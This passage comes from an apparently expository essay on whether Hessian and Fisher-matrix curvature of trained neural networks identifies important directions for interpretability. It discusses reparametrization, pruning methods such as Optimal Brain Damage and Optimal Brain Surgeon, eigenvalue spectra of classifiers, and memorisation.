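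At θ*, the Hessian of the squared version is (2/n)JᵀJ, a multiple of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the Hessian of the Kullback–Leibler version is the Fisher matrix. So anyone who ranks directions by the true Fisher matrix is in effect using a behavioural loss.

Premise 1 still needs qualification, because the behavioural loss only measures changes on inputs in the data, and it includes changes we may not care about. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), in which ablating some parts improves the training loss. Those parts are presumably left over from unfinished training, but removing them changes the outputs, so the behavioural loss goes up. The proposed remedy is to count two networks as the same if their behavioural loss is below some cutoff. How to choose the cutoff is an open problem. One suggestion is to use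 the variation between networks that differ only in their random seed.

A more basic limit is that the behavioural loss compares functions, while interpretability is also about how a network computes them. For example, if f(x) = (a + b)x, moving (a, b) in a straight line from (½, ½) to (1, 0) never changes the output, so this is a free direction. But ablating a halves the output at the start and reduces it to zero at the end. People who want to know which connection produces the output will care about the split between a and b, even if others consider it an arbitrary detail, and no loss defined on outputs can settle that disagreement.

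### Premise 2: the coordinates give a meaningful unit of distance

Consider a network with two weights in a row, f(x) = abx. The target is ab = 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. One eigenvalue is zero, along the curve ab = 1, where the weights trade off against each other. The other is a² + b², with an eigenvector proportional to (b, a). Here are two points on the curve:

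| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | x | x |
| Stiff eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Stiff direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| Curvature along a alone | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along b alone | 1 | 100 |
| Loss after setting either weight to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two networks compute the same function. At (1, 1), the stiff direction has equal components along a and b. At (10, 0.1), it lies almost entirely along b, and the curvature along b is ten thousand times the curvature along a. Both weights are indispensable in both networks, since the output is zero without either one, but if we judged by curvature we would conclude that b matters far more than a in the second network.

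Training does not remove the problem, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in this model. Weights that start out unequal in magnitude therefore stay unequal, and the curvature after training partly reflects the initial weights.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same thing happens in full-sized networks. They were arguing against the popular explanation that trained networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Their argument starts from the rescaling we saw earlier for a single rectified linear unit. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the Hessian. Entries for two weights in the first layer are divided by α²,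 entries for two weights in the second are multiplied by α², and mixed entries keep their values.

Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as we like. The Hessian at the original minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry. A small enough α makes that entry arbitrarily large if it belongs to the first layer, and a large enough α does so if it belongs to the second. The largest eigenvalue grows with the entry. In deeper networks, we can raise many eigenvalues together by shrinking every layer except the smallest and enlarging that one to compensate. If the Hessian has rank 10,000 and the smallest layer has 100 weights, Dinh and colleagues show that this can make at least 9,900 eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

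Their conclusion about generalisation has held up reasonably well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly. The relevance criterion has a more specific problem, because it compares directions within one network and rescaling changes that comparison. We can make a layer look important just by shrinking its weights and enlarging the next layer's.

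Rescaling the parameters doesn't change how many eigenvalues of the Hessian H are positive or how many are zero, because the rescaled Hessian is DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. At a minimum, the same holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. So the choice of coordinates can change the order of the directions that are not flat, but not the number of flat directions.

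#### Logarithms of the weights

The systems biologists avoided some of this trouble by differentiating with respect to the logarithms of their parameters. Dinh and colleagues give a formula for the Hessian at a minimum after a general change of coordinates. For logarithmic coordinates, the formula replaces each entry Hᵢⱼ with θᵢHᵢⱼθⱼ. In the abx example, every entry becomes 1 at every point on the curve, so the stiff eigenvalue is always 2 and the two weights always contribute equally to the stiff direction.

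This works because the rescaling symmetry multiplies weights by constants, which only shifts their logarithms, but it does not work for symmetries that mix weights. In a transformer, each attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) has a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, and only their product W_O W_V affects the output, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, this gives a 4,096-dimensional family of equivalent settings. Moving within this family adds weights to one another, and taking the logarithm of each weight does not undo that. Network weights also cross zero during training, where the logarithm is undefined.

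#### An explicit metric

Another reply is to state how we measure distance and to convert that measure whenever we change coordinates. Let G be the matrix for which dᵀGd is the squared length of a small step d. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) explains that the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H do not depend on the coordinates if G transforms as a metric. Ordinary Hessian eigenvalues are the special case in which G is the identity in the original coordinates.

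This settles any dispute between two people who describe the same network in different coordinates and agree on G, but it gives them no way to choose G. It also doesn't, by itself, reconcile the results at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because these are different points rather than one point in two coordinate systems. If G is the identity in the coordinates a and b, the stiff eigenvalues are still 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, even if we calculate in logarithms.

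Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, propose a principled way to choose the metric, based on what an experimenter can do. The Fisher matrix measures how much a model's effects change, and they add a second matrix that measures how finely an experimenter can set the parameters. An experimenter can reliably distinguish two settings that are far apart in this second metric. Whether a direction is stiff or sloppy depends on the eigenvalues of the product of the second matrix's inverse and the Fisher matrix. On this view, researchers who use the Fisher eigenvalues alone, as is usual, tacitly assume that an experimenter can adjust every parameter independently and with the same precision.

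Chvykov and Hoel also use the sum of two exponentials as their example. The two rates are the death rates of two species of bacteria, and the experimenter controls them through the doses of two antibiotics. If each antibiotic affects only one species, the ratio of the eigenvalues at (1, 1.2) is about 280, as before. In one of their cases, each drug also affects the other species, at 70% or 80% of the strength. With those numbers, the ratio at the same point rises to about 13,000. It rises because the experimenter has less control over the difference between the two rates, even though the bacteria and the measurements are the same.

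Raw Hessian eigenvalues are appropriate for an intervention that adds the same amount of noise to every weight. Rounding in fixed-point arithmetic is roughly like that, but floating-point rounding changes each weight in proportion to its size. So does ablation, in a sense, because deleting a weight changes it by 100%. If we measure each step as a fraction of the weight it changes, the metric has 1/θᵢ² on its diagonal, and we get the same eigenvalues as when we use the logarithms of the weights. For interpretability, this seems a better default than equal noise, though the problem with attention heads remains.

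#### Quotienting out the symmetries

The most thorough reply is to treat all parameter settings connected by a symmetry as a single point, and to measure curvature in the smaller space of these points, called the quotient. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. They distinguish symmetry-induced flatness, or false flatness, which arises only because different parameter settings give the same function, from intrinsic flatness. Intrinsic flatness is what remains in the quotient, where every direction changes the function.

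In the abx example, the curve ab = 1 becomes a single point. The only coordinate left is the product q = ab, and the loss is ½(q − 1)², with a curvature of 1. The zero eigenvalue, which came from the symmetry, disappears, and so does the difference between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness on the quotient and proves links between it and generalisation. The theory is less complete for transformers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) observes that transformers have richer symmetries than rescaling, and its result for them assumes that these symmetries are suitably well behaved.

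There are two reasons to doubt that quotients rescue the relevance criterion. First, we still need a metric on the quotient. Dong and Cheng measure the distance between two functions by how much their outputs on the data differ. This is a natural choice, but if the network fits its data perfectly and the loss is squared error, the metric and the Hessian are the same matrix up to a constant. The curvature is then equal in every direction of the quotient, so no direction is stiffer or sloppier than another. Chvykov and Hoel similarly note that we can always choose coordinates that make the Fisher matrix the identity at a given point. So we can use this quotient to identify which directions change the outputs, but not to rank them.

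The second is that the construction assumes we have listed all the symmetries. Dong and Cheng require every direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order to come from reordering or rescaling hidden units. This requirement fails in one of their own examples, a network that squares its hidden units, f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)². Its output depends on the weights only through the symmetric matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. With three inputs and six hidden units, the network has 24 weights, but Q has only six independent entries. At least 18 directions therefore leave the outputs unchanged to first order, and rescaling accounts for only six of them. Dong and Cheng handle this example by working with Q directly, which works when Q is already known. In a large trained network, finding the equivalent of Q is much of what interpretability researchers are trying to do.

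Each of these replies either requires us to choose a measure of distance or doesn't rank the directions at all. Choosing a measure can be reasonable, but we have to base the choice on what we want to do with the network.

### Premise 3: sensitivity predicts the cost of removal

Even with agreed units, curvature measures the effect of small changes, and removal is usually a large change. Researchers who wanted smaller networks met this problem early. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (around 1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla looked for the weights they could delete from a trained network with the least increase in error. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error would have taken too long, so they estimated the increase from a Taylor series of the error.

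Le Cun and colleagues simplified the series with three approximations. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gradient term is zero. They dropped everything beyond second order. And they ignored the cross terms between different weights, keeping only the diagonal entries of the Hessian. For a step d, what remains is ½Σhᵢdᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature along weight i. Deleting a weight θ means taking a step of −θ, so the predicted cost is

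½hθ².

They called this the weight's saliency. It depends on the curvature and on the weight's distance from zero, and the distance can easily matter more. Deleting a weight with curvature 100 and value 0.01 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.005. Deleting a weight with curvature 0.1 and value 3 raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 9 = 0.45, which is ninety times as much even though the curvature is a thousand times smaller.

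If we accept a rise in loss of 0.01, the first weight can move by about 0.014, which is more than enough to reach zero. The second can move by about 0.45, but it is 3 away from zero. We can therefore leave the exact value of a sloppy weight uncertain, within limits, but we can't safely conclude that the network would work without that weight.

Before Optimal Brain Damage, a common method was to delete the smallest weights first, which amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight. The relevance criterion instead uses only the curvature and ignores how far each weight is from zero, so it goes wrong on terms like bx².

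Saliency also addresses part of premise 2. In the abx network, the saliency of a is ½b²a² and that of b is ½a²b². Both equal ½ everywhere on the curve, and deleting either weight increases the loss by exactly ½. In general, hθ² is the curvature with respect to the logarithm of the weight, so the pruning formula agrees with the systems biologists' choice of coordinates for single weights.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones. The predicted increase matched the actual one for up to about 800 deletions (roughly 30% of the parameters). After that the prediction was too low, partly because the formula neglects cross terms and partly because deleting larger weights brings in higher-order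 effects. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters before performance changed noticeably.

They also looked at the saliencies of an earlier network with about 10,000 parameters and found that whole groups of parameters were expendable, including the second-to-last layer. Removing that layer increased the squared error tenfold on the training data and by half on new data, but the network misclassified fewer new digits. Whether the layer mattered depended on which measure we use as the loss, which brings us back to premise 1.

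#### Weights that can replace each other

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected a few years later to ignoring the cross terms. In every problem they tried, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian were often as large as the diagonal ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix and lets the other weights adjust. It looks for the step d that minimizes ½dᵀHd, subject to the q-th weight ending up at zero. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives

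d = −(θ_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q, with cost θ_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where e_q is the unit vector along weight q and [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Guidetti and colleagues' deletion test uses the same quantity, doubled. If the Hessian is diagonal, the cost reduces to ½hθ².

Suppose three weights have values 1, 1 and 0.6, and each has a curvature of 1. The first two have a cross term of 0.9 and the third has none. Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting each weight would raise the loss by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.18 respectively, so it deletes the third. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates increases of 0.095, 0.095 and 0.18, because the first two weights have nearly the same effect and either can compensate for the other. It therefore deletes one of them and raises the other from 1 to 1.9.

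Hassibi and Stork showed that the difference matters in practice. They trained a nine-weight network on XOR, which outputs yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. From one trained network, deletion by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion, the network made no errors and needed no retraining. After either of the other two deletions, it could not solve the task even with retraining. Across different starting points, only Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a correct weight every time. On three standard logic puzzles, the MONK's problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork thought the first of these pruned networks was simple enough that someone could recover the logical rules from it, and suggested that pruning might help answer the complaint that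 neural networks are unintelligible. This is an early version of the hope behind the relevance criterion, although it relies on how much deleting a weight raises the error, not on curvature alone.

They also anticipated something like the behavioural loss. When computing the Hessian, they dropped the residual piece even late in pruning, when the errors were no longer small. One reason they gave was that pruning at that stage aims to preserve the network's current behaviour, as if its own outputs had become the targets.

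The more accurate pruning formula may not be the better measure of importance for interpretability. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how much the loss would increase if a weight were removed and the others adjusted, whereas an ablation experiment leaves the others unchanged. In the three-weight example, each of the first two weights contributes substantially to the current computation, and the estimated increase of 0.095 is small only because the other weights could compensate. Mechanistic importance, as defined earlier, is closer to the increase in loss without adjustment.

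The same formula extends to whole directions. If c is the component of θ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, setting that component to zero raises the loss by ½λc² in the quadratic approximation, with no cross terms. It is less clear what this removes, because c is a weighted sum of thousands of weights and can be zero while every connection is still there. Setting a single weight to zero does remove a connection. The discussion of premise 6 covers whether eigenvectors are sensible things to remove.

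Letting the other weights adjust also makes the prediction depend heavily on the quadratic approximation, as the abx network shows. At (1, 1), lowering a and raising b by the same small amount leaves the output almost unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. Hassibi and Stork make it invertible by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to every eigenvalue. Even with the largest of these constants, the formula predicts that deleting a will increase the loss by only 0.0001 if b rises to about 2. The actual increase is 0.5, because the output is zero whenever a is zero. The settings that preserve the function lie on the curve ab = 1, which never reaches a = 0, but the second-order formula replaces this curve with its tangent line, which reaches a = 0 at b = 2.

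## The spectra of trained networks and what their stiffest directions do

The examples so far had only a few parameters, so we could write out every entry of their Hessians. VGG11, an image classifier, has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill some 3,000 terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers cannot store a matrix this large, so to learn which directions are stiff, they have to extract its eigenvalues without writing it out in full.

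### Measuring a spectrum without storing the Hessian

We can multiply the Hessian H by a vector without computing the entries of H. For a fixed vector v with one entry per parameter, the dot product ∇L·v is a single number that depends on θ, and its gradient with respect to θ is Hv. Software that computes gradients can therefore compute Hv, using a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient.

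Multiplying by H repeatedly favours the stiffest directions, because each multiplication scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues are 10 and 1, three multiplications increase the ratio between the components a thousandfold. The Lanczos method, which dates from 1950, gets more out of the same multiplications by using the intermediate vectors too. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, applies it roughly as follows:

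1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length one.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁·Hq₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁, which leaves a vector perpendicular to q₁. Record its length β₁ and divide by it to get q₂.
3. Repeat with q₂, q₃ and so on, each time subtracting the components along the current vector and the one before it.
4. Stop after M steps, where M is far smaller than the number of parameters. Build an M × M matrix with the α's on its diagonal, the β's just above and below the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Compute its eigenvalues, the outermost of which approximate the outermost eigenvalues of H.
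5. Replace each of these eigenvalues with a narrow bell curve, weighted by the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and add the curves together. Average the result over several random starting vectors.

The weights in the last step measure how much of the starting vector lies along each part of the spectrum. A random vector has, on average, an equal share along every eigenvector of H, so the height of the final curve approximates the fraction of eigenvalues near each value. In VGG11, the ten isolated eigenvalues are less than a millionth of all eigenvalues, so they show up only on a logarithmic scale.

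In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors build up and the vectors stop being perpendicular. Correcting this requires storing every vector, each with as many entries as the network has parameters. Papyan notes that another group did this with 90 vectors, spread over ten graphics processors for one dataset. Papyan's version skips the correction, keeps three vectors and runs on one processor. But without the correction, false copies of real eigenvalues appear, called "ghosts". Ghosts would make it hard to count isolated eigenvalues, but Papyan's main plots use a separate procedure for the largest eigenvalues, one for each class, and the Lanczos method only for the rest.

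### A bulk and a few outliers

Papyan credits Levent Sagun and colleagues with describing the usual pattern in 2016 and 2017. They trained some networks with two hidden layers of 30 units on synthetic data, and others with one hidden layer of 70 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their histograms showed a bulk of eigenvalues and a few much larger outliers, often as many as there were classes. They suggested that the architecture shapes the bulk while the data determine the outliers.

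VGG11 is thousands of times larger, and Papyan found the same pattern in it on several standard image datasets. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and the number of outliers was "arguably" equal to the number of classes. The pattern held for both training and test images, although the eigenvalues differed in size. Some eigenvalues were negative even after hundreds of passes through the training data, so these networks had not reached an exact minimum.

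In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues computed a separate spectrum for each layer's weights. In a version of VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, almost every layer had as many outliers as there were classes. The middle layers' spectra most resembled that of the whole network.

Both studies also split the Hessian into the Gauss-Newton matrix and a residual piece. Papyan found that the outliers come from the Gauss-Newton matrix and most of the bulk from the residual piece. Sankar and colleagues found that the residual piece was close to zero in the layers they studied, so the two studies disagree about the bulk, though they agree about the outliers. For these classifiers the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix, so the directions in which the loss is stiffest are also directions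 in which the predictions change fastest. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix may rank sloppier directions differently.

### Class means as the source of the outliers

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2018) explains the outliers by starting from the gradients that make up the Fisher matrix. In a ten-class problem, each image has ten of these gradients, one for each possible answer. Each gradient shows how to change the parameters to make its answer more probable, and the Fisher matrix weights it by the probability the network already gives that answer.

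Papyan sorts the weighted gradients into 100 groups, by the image's true class and the answer each gradient is for, and averages each group. The ten averages for correct answers are close to zero, because the loss can't fall much further when the network is already confident. The other 90 form ten clusters, one for each true class. The nine wrong-answer averages for images of cats, for example, lie close together and far from the averages for images of trucks. The centres of the ten clusters give a matrix with at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, which approximate the ten outliers.

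Class averages produce outlier eigenvalues because each class's average gradient lies along a single direction, while the variation among individual images is spread over many. Suppose ten equally common classes have average gradients of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and each image's gradient deviates from its class average by a squared distance of one, with these deviations spread evenly over the same 1,000 other directions. Averaged over all the images, the class averages contribute ten eigenvalues of 0.1, and the deviations contribute 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The ten outliers are a hundred times larger than the rest, even though the class average accounts for only half of each image's squared gradient length.

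Papyan tested this explanation by subtracting the class-mean component from the Gauss-Newton matrix of VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class, and the outliers disappeared. The clusters also appeared in other architectures and datasets, but they took time to form. In two large networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many more classes, the averages at first clustered by the answer being considered. They clustered by the true class only after 10 to 18 passes through the data.

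The 100 group averages can produce up to 100 outliers, and Papyan says only that ten of them are much larger than the others, so "one outlier per class" simplifies the count. This is still the clearest account we have of what the stiffest directions in a classifier do. A small step in the space they span changes the predictions for whole classes of images.

This also weakens the case that every layer can discriminate between the classes, which Sankar and colleagues infer from the layer-by-layer outliers. A layer's gradients depend on everything downstream of it, including the output that assigns the class. Ten class means restricted to one layer's weights are still ten vectors, and they can produce ten outliers whether or not that layer's activations separate the classes.

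### Depth can also split a spectrum

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Depth, Not Data* that a spectrum can split into two groups even when the data have no imbalance that could cause the split. They study deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by L matrices in sequence. They whiten the inputs, so all input directions vary equally and independently. The target sends r of these directions to r separate output directions, all at the same strength, and ignores the rest.

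After training, the nonzero eigenvalues form two groups, and those in the upper group are L times as large as those in the lower one. To see why, we can count the layers able to make a given change:

- **A used input and a used output.** Any of the L layers can alter how strongly one affects the other, because the signal passes through all of them. Their contributions add up to a curvature of L, in units where one layer contributes 1.
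- **An ignored input and a used output.** Only the first layer receives the ignored input, so the curvature is 1.
- **A used input and an unused output.** Only the last layer can send a signal there, so the curvature is again 1.
- **An ignored input and an unused output.** At least two layers have to change together, which has no effect at first order, so the curvature is zero.

In a simulation of a three-layer network with ten inputs, 16 outputs, 20 units in each hidden layer and r = 4, Deng and colleagues found 16 eigenvalues in the upper group and 72 in the lower one, with a ratio of about 3 between the groups. The network has 920 weights, so the other 832 eigenvalues are zero. The ratio matched the number of layers for every depth from two to seven, even with a nonlinear function after each layer.

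Depth can therefore create a gap, but this doesn't explain the outliers in classifiers. The upper group contains r² eigenvalues, so a task with ten used directions would have 100 of them, none standing out from the rest. Papyan's subtraction test also links the classifier outliers to class means. Despite the paper's title, Deng and colleagues accept that imbalanced data can split a spectrum too, and claim only that a split can occur without it.

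Deng and colleagues' result illustrates the problem with premise 2, about units of distance. The network f(x) = abx is the case L = 2, which is why its stiff eigenvalue at (1, 1) is twice the curvature with respect to the product ab. In their setting, equal changes to the overall input-output map raise the loss by equal amounts. The upper group is stiffer only because more layers can make the same change, not because the change matters more.

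### How these spectra differ from sloppy ones

Unlike a sloppy spectrum, a classifier's spectrum has a clear gap just below the outliers. Its smaller eigenvalues also crowd towards zero much more than they would if they were evenly spaced, as in a sloppy spectrum.

For VGG11 on MNIST test images, Papyan fitted a power law to part of the spectrum of the residual piece and found that the density of eigenvalues fell as |λ|⁻²·⁷ or |λ|⁻²·², depending on the estimation method. Each factor of ten in |λ| therefore contains roughly 16 to 50 times fewer eigenvalues than the factor of ten below it. A spectrum that is even on a logarithmic scale, with density proportional to 1/λ, would have the same number in each. The residual piece also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas the JᵀJ matrices of the sloppy-model literature cannot have negative eigenvalues.

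Some artificial networks are sloppy in the original sense. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, describes a linear recurrent network of 100 neurons that feed signals to one another. The network must reproduce a randomly chosen filter, a rule for how the output responds over time to an input. When only the 100 weights that read out the neurons' activity vary, the eigenvalues spread over many factors of ten. Their spacing on a logarithmic scale becomes almost perfectly even as stronger connections give the network a wider range of time scales. When the 10,000 connections between neurons vary instead, only about 100 eigenvalues are significantly different from zero. These span about five factors of ten, and all but a few are evenly spaced.

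This network resembles the radioactive mixture more than it resembles an image classifier. A linear recurrent network responds to a brief input with a sum of exponentials, some of which may oscillate, and sums of decaying exponentials tend to be sloppy. An image classifier sorts separate images into a few groups, and the class means dominate the top of its spectrum.

Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) report soft modes, their name for directions with very small eigenvalues, in all five systems they studied in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, including this recurrent network and a deep image classifier. For an array of 1,141 light receptors, they measured performance by how much information the array captures about a scene. A regular lattice did best, but Bialek reports that a completely random arrangement was only a few per cent worse. The same kind of displacement can be stiff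 in an insect eye, because moving a receptor there also changes the size of its lens, which affects the blur.

The term "soft" covers a wide range of spectra. For a problem in fly development, where cells must infer their position in the embryo from the levels of two gene products, the eigenvalues span "a decade or more", well below the three decades (a factor of 1,000) that some authors require of a sloppy model. Having many parameters does not guarantee soft modes. Bialek reports that a deep network trained on images with random labels does not have a sloppy spectrum.

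These spectra interest Bialek because they let biological parameters vary between individuals with little loss of performance. If we fix the amount of variability per parameter, the average loss is proportional to the number of parameters times the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. With 11 parameters and all eigenvalues equal to 1, this product is 11. If the eigenvalues instead start at 1 and each is a tenth of the one before, the geometric mean is 10⁻⁵ and the product is 0.00011.

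But Bialek does not conclude that the soft directions are dispensable. Each one combines parameters that are physical properties of the system, such as the strength of a synapse. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a gene network in the fly embryo. The network's soft directions do not mean that we can delete a gene and keep the same performance, even if every other parameter readjusts.

### Are eigenvectors the units of the computation?

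Premise 6 of the argument for the relevance criterion was that each eigenvector corresponds to something the network does. Papyan's class means offer some support for this, since they connect the stiffest directions to recognisable categories. Researchers have also studied what these directions do in training, and how moving the weights along them or removing the other directions affects the network.

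#### Gradients and the top subspace

Papyan recounts a 2018 finding by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. The gradients lay mostly in the space spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors, and the number of these eigenvectors was about the number of classes. This doesn't establish that the network does its learning in that space. Song, Ahn and Yun asked whether it does in a 2025 paper, *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, and a loss with two parameters shows why the question is worth asking.

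At a = 0.05, b = 1, the loss ½(100a² + b²) has gradient (5, 1), so the stiff direction, a, accounts for 96% of the gradient's squared length. The loss is 0.625, of which 0.125 comes from a and 0.5 from b. Training only along a can lower the loss no further than 0.5, while training only along the sloppy direction, b, achieves 80% of the possible improvement by lowering it to 0.125.

This happens because the gradient along an eigenvector is the distance from the minimum multiplied by the eigenvalue, so even a small error in a stiff direction produces a large gradient. Batch noise can keep recreating such errors. Finding the gradient in the top subspace therefore doesn't show that the network is learning anything there.

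#### Separating two ways of classifying

A more direct test is to use Hessian eigenvectors to disable one part of a network's computation and leave another intact. Experimenters tried this with a small image classifier that could identify the label from either a handwritten digit or a pattern. They generated random black-and-white patterns, gave each a label from 0 to 9, and averaged each pattern pixel by pixel with a handwritten digit that had the same label. After training on the combined images, the classifier was about 95% accurate on them. It also scored above 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned to use both. The main test used a version with extra pretraining that made it accurate on each alone as well.

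To damage the network's ability to read digits, the researchers took a top eigenvector of the Hessian computed on digits alone, removed its components along the top eigenvectors of the Hessian computed on patterns alone, and moved the weights along what was left. This raised the loss on digits while largely sparing performance on patterns, and the reverse procedure also worked. At least among the top eigenvectors, reading digits and recognizing patterns depended on largely independent directions.

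The separation relied on the experimenters knowing both methods in advance and having data that isolated each one. The eigenvectors of the Hessian for the combined images don't divide cleanly into a set for digits and a set for patterns. A more elaborate search broke a single circuit without such data, but in a much simpler network trained on modular addition. These results suggest that we can use stiff directions to locate a mechanism once we have inputs that depend on it, but they don't show that we can identify a network's mechanisms from the ordinary spectrum alone.

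#### Shared structure and memorised examples

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network's stiffest directions hold general patterns it has learned from the data or particular examples it has memorised. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The noise images have no features that predict their labels, so a network can classify them correctly only by memorising them. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, until it classified every training image correctly. Then, for one layer at a time, they computed the exact Fisher matrix and set the layer's weights to zero along every eigenvector except the top k.

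In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough to bring accuracy on ordinary images close to its maximum, while the network classified less than 30% of the noise images correctly. These eigenvectors had mostly kept what the ordinary images share. There are several times more of them than the ten classes, so some directions below the gap that separates the outliers still matter. In the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and noise images rose together throughout as k increased.

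The choice of data used to compute the Fisher matrix matters here as well. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the top directions separated correct labels from memorised wrong ones well when the group computed the matrix from correctly labelled images only, but the separation was much weaker when they included the mislabelled images. They then treated all the layers together, ignoring interactions between them. The top directions still mainly captured the correct labelling when the group used only correctly labelled images, but the separation broke down when they included the mislabelled ones. Across the whole network, then, the method worked only if the group had already removed the mislabelled images from the data used to compute the curvature.

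The group found a similar effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each input contained several examples of a hidden linear rule, and the transformer had to predict the next output. During training it first learned to work out new rules, then lost much of this ability as it memorised the rules in its training set. In the second of its three blocks, keeping only the top directions of the MLP, which processes each position separately, recovered about half of the lost ability. Doing the same to that block's attention weights made performance worse on both old and new rules.

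Bernstein and colleagues also describe 2025 work on language models by Merullo and colleagues, who used K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix that a later section explains. Merullo and colleagues found reasoning-like structure in the top directions and memorised text in lower ones. We should be careful about applying the classifier results literally to language models. A language model's classes are its possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are usually tens of thousands of them, so "one outlier per class" would no longer describe a handful of directions.

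#### Subspaces and single eigenvectors

These experiments give reasonable evidence that groups of stiff directions encode things many inputs share, such as class distinctions and general features of images. They give much less reason to interpret a single eigenvector, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular even when the parameter directions behind a network's different functions are not. For example, if two classes have average gradients of equal length, 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors of the matrix they produce point along the sum and the difference of the two averages, with eigenvalues in a ratio of 3 to 1. Each eigenvector involves both classes equally, so neither represents a single class.

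Eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues are also unstable. If a matrix has eigenvalues of 1.01 and 1.00 along two axes, adding a cross term of only 0.01 rotates its eigenvectors by about 32 degrees. A slightly different sample of data could easily cause a change that small. We can still interpret the plane containing both eigenvectors, because it stays the same, but an interpretation of either eigenvector alone may not hold for the new sample.

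## Why most directions in a trained network are nearly flat

Nearly all the eigenvalues in the classifier spectra above lie close to zero, partly because the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than the Jacobian has rows. The Jacobian has one row for each output on each training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which gives 500,000 rows, so at least 98% of VGG11's 28 million Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are exactly zero.

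More data would lift this limit but not remove the flatness. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the mass of eigenvalues near zero persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters, and even in the expected loss, which averages over the data distribution instead of a sample. So the flatness must also come from the network, the task or the kind of data. We need to know which before we can say whether a flat direction is irrelevant.

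### Redundancy within a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues trace zero eigenvalues to three kinds of redundancy inside a network: dependent activations, dependent gradients, and units that switch on and off together. They start from the gradient for a single weight. Suppose activation aⱼ in one layer feeds unit i in the next through the weight Wᵢⱼ, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the network's output f with respect to unit i's total input. The chain rule gives

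∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢaⱼ.

The gradient for each weight is the incoming activation times the backpropagated gradient. If a is the vector of incoming activations and g is the vector of backpropagated gradients for an output, changing the weight matrix by a small matrix D changes that output by gᵀDa to first order. If this change is zero for every output on every input in the data, the behavioural loss has zero curvature along D.

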